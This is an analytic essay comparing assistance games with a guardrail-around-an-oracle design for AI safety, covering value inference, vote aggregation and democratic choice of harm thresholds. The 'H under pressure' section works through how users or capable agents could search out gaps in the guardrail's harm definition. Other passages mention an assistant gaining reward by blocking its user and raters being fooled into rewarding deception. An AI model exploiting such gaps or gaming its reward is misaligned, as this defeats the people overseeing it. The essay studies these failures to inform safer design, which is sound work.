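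What the AI infers about a person's values depends heavily on its model of how people behave. Suppose a man buys cigarettes on eight days out of ten. An AI that assumes people act on what they value will conclude that he values smoking and keep ordering cigarettes for him. An AI that assumes addicts often act against their own values might conclude that he wants to quit, and stop ordering them. Both assumptions predict the same purchases, so observing more purchases would not favour either. The AI could ask him, but it would then need a model of how candidly smokers answer.

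Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) makes a similar point: the approach depends on machines learning what humans truly prefer, and people have long struggled to work out their own preferences. So assistance games also move part of the value specification problem, because designers have to specify how a person's wants turn into actions instead of specifying the wants themselves.

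A robot can fail to learn even a simple preference. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, studied a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes out of blocks. At one stage, the first shape requires the next block to go at the side, while the second allows it at the side or on top. A robot that assumes the person ignores it while building will treat a block at the side as weak evidence for the first shape. If it gave the first shape a probability of b beforehand, its new probability is at most 2b / (1 + b). When b is 0.25, the new probability is at most 0.4, so the robot still expects the second shape and finishes that one, even when the person wants the first. Whenever b is below a third, the person can't prevent this at that stage, however rational the robot assumes them to be.

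Lazarski and Fisac's remedy is a robot that expects people to choose actions for what those actions convey. It treats a block placed at the side as a signal, because a person who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top. They prove that in one class of games this robot identifies the goal in a single step, whatever it believed at first. Outside such classes, they write, computing the best strategy while the robot is working is generally intractable.

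### Several people, and people who mean harm

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) points out that an AI acting for several people, or "principals", can't match all of their preferences perfectly when they want different things. Somebody has to decide how the AI combines those preferences, such as by adding up the principals' rewards or looking only at whoever is worst off.

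Suppose three farmers share a well, and an AI chooses between two watering schedules.

| | Farmer 1 | Farmer 2 | Farmer 3 | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule A | 10 | 10 | 1 | 21 | 1 |
| Schedule B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 |

An AI that maximizes the farmers' total reward chooses A, while one that protects the worst-off farmer chooses B. Knowing exactly what each farmer wants would not settle which rule to use.

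The farmers may also have a reason to mislead the AI. If it adds up rewards and Farmer 3 acts as though B were worth 10 to him, B's total rises to 22 and the AI chooses it. Farmer 3 gains 5 by exaggerating, and the other two lose 4 each. Fickinger and colleagues use a classic result from voting theory to show how hard this is to prevent when people demonstrate their preferences to an AI that then acts for all of them. When the demonstrations matter little compared with what the AI does afterwards, any rule that involves no chance and gives everyone a best strategy that doesn't depend on the others must either limit the AI to two possible outcomes or let one person decide.

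They also found such a case in a simulated grid world, where a person got a better result by demonstrating something other than their preferred route. The temptation to pretend shrinks when the demonstration itself has consequences. If a farmer had to water his own field by schedule B for a month to prove how much he liked it, he would lose something by pretending.

Russell's slides list further difficulties. The economist John Harsanyi showed that if people agree about how likely different futures are, an efficient policy maximises a weighted sum of their preferences, but his result doesn't determine the weights. If people disagree about the future, Russell and two colleagues found that the weights shift towards those whose predictions come true. An AI that added up rewards would give everything to a "utility monster", the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea of a being that gets far more out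 of everything than other people do. Russell's "Somalia problem" is about loyalty, since a household robot that counted everybody's welfare equally might leave its owner's dinner uncooked to go and help people in much greater need.

BBC Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us* compares this to how a moral person or government should act, except that the machine has no preferences of its own. Its self-interest therefore doesn't affect the decision, but someone must still decide whom it should serve.

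A loyal AI is dangerous when its user is malicious. In the one-person game, the AI's payoff is the user's reward, so if the user wants a rival dead, the AI has a reason to help. The off switch doesn't protect the rival, because the user controls it and approves of the plan. An AI that also counted the rival's preferences would refuse if the user stood to gain 10 and the rival to lose 1,000. But it would no longer be loyal to its user, and its designers would have to decide whether pleasure in another person's death should count at all.

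A guardrail has a clear advantage here. If H is "somebody is poisoned", the guardrail protects the rival no matter who asks the question. The designers don't have to weigh the poisoner's wishes against the victim's, but they still have to decide whose poisoning counts.

### Assistance games in practice

Until recently, researchers had tried assistance games only on very small problems, mostly with ten or fewer possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one based on the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house, and an AI helps without seeing the plan. The grid has 1,100 positions and ten types of block, including air, so there are more than 10^400 possible goals. A correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1.

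A standard reinforcement learning method failed because most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero instead trains a network to predict both the goal and the person's next actions, then searches ahead using those predictions. With a simulated person, the assistant built 27% of the house and cut the person's block placements and removals from 200 to 158.

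Human participants rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5. They gave 4.0 to an expert human helper and 1.7 to an assistant that had learned by imitating one. The AssistanceZero assistant also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

Laidlaw and colleagues also had to supply a model of the builder. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared eight models. Those that assumed near-perfect play predicted real actions badly. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation of the recordings with planning.

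The experiment is good evidence that an AI can act well while unsure which of a vast number of goals a person has. It is weaker evidence about values, because every goal in the game is an arrangement of blocks, so the true goal was certain to be among those the AI considered. Nobody has a comparable list of everything a patient or a voter might care about. Laidlaw and colleagues outline a version for language models in which one model plays the user and another judges whether the assistant completed the task, but the judge's criteria for success would need to be right.

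*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies assistance games to conversation. Its system, REVOIR, uses a language model to generate and weight several guesses about what the user means. It then simulates how the user might answer a question and estimates how much better its next action would be with that answer. It asks only if the estimated improvement outweighs a penalty for asking, which the user can set.

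In tests on household tasks with simulated users, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences. A system trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. When users could easily correct a mistake afterwards, REVOIR often calculated that asking first gained nothing. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. But REVOIR doesn't have access to the user's true reward either, so it uses a language model's estimate of how well an action would suit each guess about what the user wants.

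Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) avoid inferring a reward in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They train a coding assistant to increase the user's empowerment, meaning the user's ability to bring about the changes they want. The training needs only existing text, without ratings from people. In a study, 18 participants preferred the assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. The method needs much less information about what a particular person values, but it doesn't protect third parties, since an assistant can also empower somebody who wants to do harm.

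### What it would mean to relocate the problem

A design relocates the value specification problem if people must still supply the same information about values, just as precisely, somewhere else. It shrinks the problem if they can supply less information or be less precise, and solves it if they need to supply none. A guardrail doesn't solve the problem, since somebody must choose H, α and A_safe.

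| | Assistance game | Guardrail around an oracle |
|---|---|---|
| How much people must specify | Possible preferences, their starting probabilities and a model of behaviour | One event and two thresholds |
| How exact it must be | Exact enough to pick the better action | Exact enough to sort ordinary answers, and far more exact if somebody searches for gaps |
| Who supplies it | Users through what they do, designers for the rest | Designers, in advance and for everyone |
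| How visible it is | Depends on the system | H and the thresholds are open to inspection |
| What an error does | The AI pursues the wrong thing until somebody corrects it | The system releases a harmful answer or withholds a useful one |

The guardrail requires less information about values than a full description of a person's preferences does. With 1,000 possible outcomes, describing how strongly a person prefers each to the others takes 998 numbers, after one outcome is set at 0 and another at 1. H requires only a yes or no for each outcome. The oracle can do without most of the information about values because people still make the choices. For example, the designers don't have to know whether a user would rather grow tulips or potatoes, because the user reads the answer and decides what to plant.

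Much of that reduction disappears when a guardrail supervises an AI agent. The agent does choose what to plant, so somebody has to give it a goal or have it learn one. The designers then need both the preferences and the yes-or-no labels. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this division in the 2025 paper. They contrast guardrails with attempts to fully embed human values in an AI, and recommend guardrails especially where perfect alignment is infeasible.

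Neither design has to be exact in ordinary use. In the office-supplies example, the AI can infer from the person's choice of one paperclip and one staple only that θ lies between about 0.45 and 0.55, but the best action is the same throughout that range. Similarly, if designers set H at 1,000 deaths when they should have set it at 900, the error affects only answers that make a death toll between those figures more or less likely. The thresholds leave less room for error because they set how much harm the designers will accept to get an answer.

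The guardrail does move authority from users to designers. If a user dislikes what an assistance AI does, they can act differently, and the AI may learn from that. But a doctor whose question the guardrail refuses cannot change H by objecting. The objection reaches the Predictor only if somebody adds it to later training data, and even then H stays the same until the designers rewrite it.

In return, outsiders can read the designers' decisions in H, dispute them and test them against cases. An assistance AI's beliefs about a person, by contrast, may be spread through millions of numbers in a network, though REVOIR writes its guesses in plain language. Outsiders cannot see everything about the guardrail either, because H also influences how training divides its effort.

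The designs differ most in what happens after an error. Suppose the designers forget about bees. An assistance AI that runs an orchard and considers only preferences about fruit and cost will spray whenever the fruit saved is worth more than the spray costs. The owner can still stop it, but the AI cannot represent the owner's reason and may conclude that the owner dislikes the cost. An oracle whose H leaves out bees will accurately report how much fruit the spray would save, and an owner who cares about bees can still decide not to spray.

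A veto also gives the system nothing to maximise. An agent with the goal of preventing traffic deaths might try to get cars banned, whereas a guardrail with H as "somebody dies in traffic" can only withhold answers. A poor choice of H can make the guardrail withhold the wrong answers, but it doesn't give the system a goal to pursue in the world.

Laidlaw and colleagues ran into a small example of what a maximiser can do with a slightly wrong reward. To help the failing assistant learn, they tried rewarding it only for the blocks it placed, instead of for everything the pair built. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might get more reward by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

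So the guardrail shrinks the problem for an oracle that answers ordinary questions. People supply less information, can be less exact, and still decide what to do with an answer. The objection that the guardrail only moves the problem is much more serious when somebody or something is trying to get past H.

### H under pressure

H is most likely to fail under optimization pressure, when a process searches many options for the ones that score best by some measure. Such a search tends to find options that score well because the measure is wrong about them. Bengio and colleagues grant in the 2026 paper that a definition that could withstand this pressure would arguably solve alignment, but they say H doesn't have to be perfect for their purposes.

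The strength of that reply depends on where the outputs come from. If 10,000 of a million possible answers are dangerous and H misses 10 of those, a user whose question is unrelated to those 10 has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting one. Most safety engineers would be pleased with such a filter.

A user who will accept any dangerous answer can search for one that the same H misses. Each dangerous answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being missed. If the user can try 1,000 of them, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is 63%. With 5,000 tries it is over 99%. H is no less accurate than before, but the number of its mistakes now matters less than whether the user can find one.

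A capable agent can find the mistake without wanting to do harm. Suppose an agent proposes whichever plan scores highest among those the guardrail allows. Of its million plans, all but one are harmless and score at most 5. The last scores 8 because it skips a safety test that slows the others down. If H covers the resulting accident, the agent proposes a plan that scores 5. If H doesn't, the agent proposes the dangerous plan every time, although H is wrong about only one plan in a million. Bengio and colleagues themselves warn in the 2025 paper that an AI's computing power could amplify a small ambiguity in its safety instructions, and that a highly capable AI with conflicting goals might find convoluted readings that get round the rules.

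Some gaps are in the Predictor's estimates rather than in H. Suppose α is 0.1 and every version of a dangerous answer truly raises the log-odds of H by 0.3. If the Predictor's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, a version gets through when the error is at least two standard deviations too low, which happens 2.3% of the time. With 100 versions and independent errors, the chance that at least one gets through is 90%. Halving the standard deviation reduces that chance to about 0.3%.

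More computing power can therefore improve the estimates, at least where the data support a good forecast, but it can't fix a definition of H that leaves out a harm such as financial ruin.

Several features of the Scientist AI reduce the pressure. Most importantly, the Predictor shouldn't be searching for harmful answers that slip past H, because consequence-invariant training, if it works as intended, doesn't reward finding them. H then has to withstand pressure only from outside. An assistance AI, by contrast, always searches for the action with the highest expected reward, which puts its own list of preferences under pressure. The Scaffold does apply a little pressure when it picks the self-fulfilling forecast with the lowest estimated risk of H, but it usually has few candidates to choose from.

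A user can't get past the guardrail's forecast of poisonings by rewording a question about a toxin. If the system keeps a record of earlier questions, a long series of attempts is evidence of what the user intends, which can raise the predicted harm of answering. The attempts in the calculations above would then not be independent, and later ones could be less likely to succeed.

Contextualization may also help. When a text contains an instruction to ignore the rules, the system records that somebody wrote the instruction and does not treat it as a command. Bengio and colleagues expect this to partially protect against hostile inputs, but it does not address an honest forecast of an event that H leaves out. A search is most likely to come from hostile users or from agents built on top of the Predictor, and the safety theorem covers neither.

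Referring doubtful cases to people helps less against a search than in the archive example. The system refers a case only if the guardrail detects a possible problem, and it detects none when an output falls into a gap in H. Human reviewers can also make mistakes. Laidlaw and colleagues note that human raters can be fooled into approving unhelpful behaviour, and that training on their approval can reward deception. If a search turned up requests that reviewers misjudged half the time, the value of asking in the archive example would fall from 6 to −1.

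The reply that H need not be perfect therefore holds for ordinary questions but fails when H alone has to stop a determined search. In that case, the guardrail comes close to only moving the problem. Designers still don't have to say which harmless outcomes people prefer, so they supply less information than a full account of human values. But they have to separate harmful outcomes from harmless ones correctly everywhere the search can reach, which could be almost anywhere for a very capable agent with a broad task.

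Designers can make the guardrail harder to evade by choosing a narrow H. "An outbreak kills more than 1,000 people" has few loopholes, because it is hard to cause such an outbreak in a way that doesn't count as one. But it doesn't cover bankruptcy at all, so a user who wanted to bankrupt a rival wouldn't need a loophole. A broad H such as "somebody suffers a serious setback" covers far more of what people care about, but it has many more borderline cases to exploit.

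## Whether a fair procedure can make the rule neutral

A narrow H is also easier to agree on, which suggests another defence of the guardrail. Its defenders can admit that the rule contains values but argue that these need not be the designers' own. H and the thresholds could come from a procedure that people accept as fair, much as judges take their rules from a constitution they did not write.

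Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, made the general case for this approach. He argued that designers should look for principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair, rather than look for the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even if designers found the true theory, they could not convince everyone of it by evidence and reason alone, so they would be imposing it on people who reasonably disagreed.

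### Catastrophes that nearly everyone rejects

Gabriel borrows from Rawls the idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions or philosophies endorse the same principle, each for their own reasons. A Catholic may oppose the release of an engineered virus because life is sacred, a utilitarian because of the suffering, and a nationalist because it would kill compatriots. If H is "an engineered virus kills more than a million people", all three can support a guardrail against H without accepting each other's reasons. This is probably as close as a guardrail can get to a neutral justification.

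In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree, by the end of 2026, on uses and behaviours of AI that nobody should ever permit. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Bengio and Russell. The campaign describes red lines as the minimum states can agree on, since even rivals want to avoid disasters that cross borders. Participants in its six workshops independently raised the same six dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children.

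A guardrail needs a more precise definition than a list of dangers provides. The campaign gives examples but endorses no specific red line, and leaves the wording to scientists and diplomats. One example would ban AI systems that persuade better than human experts and are used to manipulate large populations. Two political parties could both support that ban and still each regard its own advertising as persuasion and the other's as manipulation. Gabriel describes a similar weakness in 84 ethical codes for AI that other researchers had compared. The codes agreed on five principles, including fairness and avoiding harm, but differed over what the principles meant and whom they bound. Companies had written more of the codes than any other group, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America had little part in them.

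Governments have not settled the wording either. On 23 November 2026, five weeks before the campaign's deadline, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for the most advanced systems, common methods for evaluating risks, and independent oversight, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. Guterres made the first appeal at a summit in Barbados, where Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that all countries should be free to develop and apply AI as they see fit. That freedom conflicts with a common baseline if a country's choices fall below it.

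Agreeing on H also doesn't settle α. A guardrail can't forbid a harm outright, as a red line does, because a guardrail that tolerated no added probability of harm would block every answer. People who all consider a pandemic unacceptable can still disagree about whether better vaccines are worth a one-in-a-billion increase in its probability.

Gabriel's second approach, also from Rawls, is to ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. He thinks they would probably want AI to be safe, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off most. But people behind the veil could still disagree about the threshold, even though none of them could favour their own position. Suppose a country has 10 million people. Under a strict threshold, 100 of them die each year because the system withholds medical answers. Under a lenient one, nobody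 dies that way, but each year there is a 1 in 200,000 chance of an outbreak that kills everyone. Someone who wanted only to minimise their own risk of death would choose the lenient threshold, which lowers it from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000. Someone who thought the loss of a whole country worse than the sum of its deaths would choose the strict one.

An H limited to catastrophes also leaves out everyday harms. If H covers only mass deaths, the guardrail lets the oracle give the toxin recipe to someone who plans to poison one person. Designers who choose this H put other people's access to the recipe ahead of the victim's safety, and many people would object. To protect the victim, designers need a broader H, which people agree on less.

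### Taking the limits from law

Law already covers many everyday harms, from murder to fraud and negligence. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, argue that legal rules have a public legitimacy that a company's specifications lack, because a democracy ideally makes its laws through an open and accountable process. Law also has methods for balancing competing interests and adapting old rules to new technology. They recommend law as a lower bound, to be combined with other approaches.

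Designers first have to choose whose law to use. Kolt and colleagues list as options the places where the AI operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is, and where the people it affects live. They add that it is unclear whether legislators, courts, developers or users should make this choice. Suppose H is "somebody breaks the law", and a union organiser asks whether a six-hour stoppage at a port would spoil the fruit waiting there. The Predictor's answer is 0.1, which makes the organiser more likely to call a strike.

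| Whose law defines H | Status of the strike | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The organiser's country | Illegal | Withhold |
| The AI company's country | Legal | Release |
| The country with the servers | Legal after ten days' notice | Depends on the notice |
| The fruit owner's country | Legal, but the union must pay for losses | Depends on whether H includes civil wrongs |

Even within one country, judges may disagree about whether to follow a law's wording or its purpose. A ban on "aiding the enemy" might cover bandages on one reading but not the other.

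A guardrail that enforces an unjust law could also make the law harder to change. Workers in many countries, for example, won the right to strike partly by striking illegally. *Learning societal values from law* supports drawing an AI's values from law, provided that only human, democratic governments make the law. That condition prevents AI from writing its own limits, but it gives no guidance for users whose government is not democratic.

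Human rights could set a minimum that national laws may not override. Gabriel notes that African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all offer justifications for them. He also says that negative rights, such as the right not to be attacked, have wide support but don't cover every situation, while positive rights, such as a right to health care, cover more but have much less support. The release rule suits negative rights better, because it can block a harmful answer but can never require a helpful one. A right to health care can influence the rule only if H is broad enough that deaths prevented by an answer offset deaths it causes.

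### Asking the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. The organisers turned the proposals with enough support into a "constitution", a list of principles that guides a model's training. It shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's own constitution. A model trained on the public version did about as well on language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's version, and showed less social bias. The experiment demonstrated that developers can train a model on principles from the public, but all the participants lived in one country, and the organisers decided how much support a principle needed.

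In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. They ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained their choices. An AI model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with this model about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

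The 80% figure may overstate how well the Model Spec itself matched public opinion. OpenAI acknowledges that it had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data, which probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes and reviewed them internally. It adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest, and it was less willing to change the Spec's higher-level rules. It did not check the final proposals with the participants. It concedes that people judged each prompt in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. This is a serious gap for a guardrail, because setting a threshold means making a trade-off. For example, a participant's ranking of four answers about pesticides does not show how many poisonings they would accept to save a harvest.

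According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI declined to allow tailored political content or erotica for adults, although participants favoured both changes. In October 2025 the company announced that it would allow erotica after all, and its chief executive defended the decision (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, 2025). By March 2026 OpenAI had retreated again. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) attributes this to a new focus on business customers and to problems in testing, such as difficulty removing references to incest. OpenAI may have had good reasons each time, but it made all three decisions itself.

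*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes a framework for judging how far an organisation uses democratic processes to make its decisions. OpenAI's exercise was a consultation, since the company kept the final say. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company says it is still investing in such exercises to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves.

### Counting the votes

A binding vote would take the final say away from the company, but someone would have to choose how to count the votes. Suppose three voters must decide which single harm the guardrail should check for.

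| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Outbreaks | Fraud | Self-harm |
| Ben | Fraud | Self-harm | Outbreaks |
| Chloe | Self-harm | Outbreaks | Fraud |

Ana and Chloe prefer outbreaks to fraud, Ana and Ben prefer fraud to self-harm, and Ben and Chloe prefer self-harm to outbreaks. Whichever harm they choose, two of the three would rather have a different one. If they vote first between outbreaks and fraud, outbreaks win that vote and then lose to self-harm. If they start with fraud and self-harm, fraud wins and then loses to outbreaks. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore determine the result.

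The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. Kenneth Arrow later proved that, with three or more options, every method of combining voters' rankings into one consistent ranking violates at least one of a few mild conditions, such as not letting a single voter dictate the outcome. Gabriel concludes that a perfect method probably doesn't exist, but he thinks democratic debate can help people compare proposals and build support for the better ones.

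Voting on α is easier, because it is a single number. Suppose Ana wants 0.01, Ben 0.1 and Chloe 1, and each prefers values closer to their own. Then 0.1 beats each of the others two votes to one. If they took the average instead, the result would be 0.37, and Chloe could raise it to about 1.04 by pretending to want 3. She can't move the middle value by exaggerating. But a majority vote counts everyone equally, however much they have at stake. If Chloe is the nurse on the remote island, she loses far more from a strict threshold than Ana would from a lenient one.

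Collective Constitutional AI used software to sort voters into groups with similar opinions, and the organisers favoured proposals that had support in every group instead of using a simple majority. Suppose one group has 80% of the voters and another has 20%. A first proposal has the support of 90% of the large group and 10% of the small one, while a second has the support of 60% of each. The first has more support overall, 74% against 60%, but the second scores higher if the organisers multiply the groups' levels of support, 0.36 against 0.09. Multiplying protects the small group, but it also lets that group block something most people want.

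### Letting users set their own thresholds

If no single rule suits everyone, users could choose their own. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) promised customisable behaviour, with guardrails to reduce the risk of real harm. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) described ChatGPT as adaptable but objective by default. Each user of a Scientist AI could have a personal α for harm to themselves. The terminally ill woman could then find out whether the clinic abroad would accept her, and a recovering gambler could block betting odds, without either having to live by the other's view of a good life.

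Letting users choose the threshold works only if the risk falls on the person who accepts it. A poisoner would choose the highest α available, so designers can't let users set the threshold for harm to others. People also disagree about where to draw the line between harm to oneself and harm to others. A gambler who lowers his own protection may lose the money his children live on, and somebody has to decide whether that counts as harm to himself or to them.

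Communities could set thresholds for their own members, but members can share answers with outsiders. Suppose 100 communities each choose a threshold for questions about viruses, and each has an independent 1% chance of choosing one that allows a dangerous answer. The chance that at least one does so is 63%. A member of that community could then post the answer online, so the most lenient community would have decided for all the others. Local choice works better for answers that are of little use elsewhere, such as a forecast about one person's savings.

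Users with different thresholds would also share the system threshold. If A_safe is 1 and increases in the log-odds of H add up, two answers that each add 0.5 reach the limit. Twenty cautious users whose answers would each have added 0.05 then get no answers. Designers could give each user a separate allowance, but they would have to decide how large it should be and whether users could trade it.

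### Designers as honest brokers

Pielke's *The Honest Broker* suggests a more modest role for designers. He distinguishes an issue advocate, who tries to narrow a decision to a favoured option, from an honest broker, who widens or clarifies the options and leaves the choice to others. He also describes a science arbiter, who answers factual questions from decision-makers, much as the Predictor would.

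A guardrail narrows the options of the people it refuses, so it can't be an honest broker for them. But its designers could be honest brokers for whoever sets the rule. For example, they could give a parliament a table like this one (the figures here are invented for illustration).

| α | Harmless medical questions refused each year | Added chance of a mass poisoning each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 40,000 | 1 in 10 million |
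| 0.1 | 5,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 | 200 | 1 in 50,000 |

The Predictor could estimate both sets of figures without preferring any of the thresholds, and members of parliament could choose one without knowing what log-odds are. But the designers would influence the choice by deciding what goes into the table. If they listed refusals but not the deaths that refusals cause, a strict threshold would look less harmful than it is.

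The system's design also limits the options. Gabriel points out that how developers build an AI can affect which values they can give it. In a Scientist AI, H has to be a yes-or-no event, and the release rule has no term for benefit. If the public wanted the system to weigh a patient's need against a small risk to others, no value of α would achieve that, even one chosen by a fair vote.

### Authority without neutrality

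Bengio and colleagues leave H and A_safe to the designers, but H is a sentence in ordinary language, so a parliament or a citizens' assembly could write it instead. Bengio has suggested a democratic process for clarifying which harms matter, and he supports international red lines. *Introducing LawZero* proposes "The protection of human joy and endeavour" as a guiding principle for every frontier AI system. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he writes that "effective governance and a different training framework" can correct the misbehaviour of current AI agents. In these statements Bengio favours public limits on AI but does not specify who should have the final say over H.

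Fornasiere and colleagues compare the separation between the generator and the neutral estimator to the separation of powers, in which a court impartially evaluates charges that the police bring. A court can be impartial about whether someone broke the law because a legislature has already decided what the law forbids. LawZero has not yet proposed a body to make that decision for the Scientist AI.

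The UN has begun to separate evidence from decisions in a similar way. Guterres told the Security Council that its new scientific panel gives all countries the same evidence, while its Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every country a voice. Giving countries an equal voice is itself a choice about whom to represent. If the Dialogue gave each country one vote, a citizen of Barbados would have about 5,000 times as much influence as a citizen of India.

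Even if everyone accepted a body's authority to choose H, the rule it chose could still favour one moral view over another. Suppose a country holds a fair referendum on whether the guardrail should treat every assisted death as a harm, and 60% vote yes. The voting method is neutral in a technical sense, because it treats both options alike and the result would flip if every voter changed sides. But the outcome is not neutral for the terminally ill woman, who voted no and now can't get her answer because of a moral view she rejects. Gabriel argues that democratic endorsement can make principles binding in a way that good arguments alone cannot, so she may have reason to accept the rule, as she would accept a tax she had voted against, even though it favours her opponents' view.

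A rule can also be nearly neutral without any public authority behind it. An engineer who blocks recipes for nerve gas without consulting anyone has no mandate, but hardly anybody disputes the values behind the refusal.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, argue that uncertainty about values leaves a gap in the justification of any AI's rules, which democratic approaches try to fill by political means. They warn that alignment could still become illegitimate coercion. Their analysis points towards combining expert judgement with public participation, along with safeguards against monopolies over AI. If the woman could turn to another system with a different H, losing the vote would matter much less to her. But competition can't be the safeguard for questions about engineered viruses, because a single lenient system could release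 the answer. Those questions need a limit that binds every system, so people who disagree with the limit couldn't switch to a system without it.

They would at least need a way to change it. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, since past societies accepted serious injustices that their members did not recognise. The guardrail makes revision fairly easy, because people can rewrite H without changing what the Predictor is meant to estimate. They might still have to train the Predictor further on the new harm.
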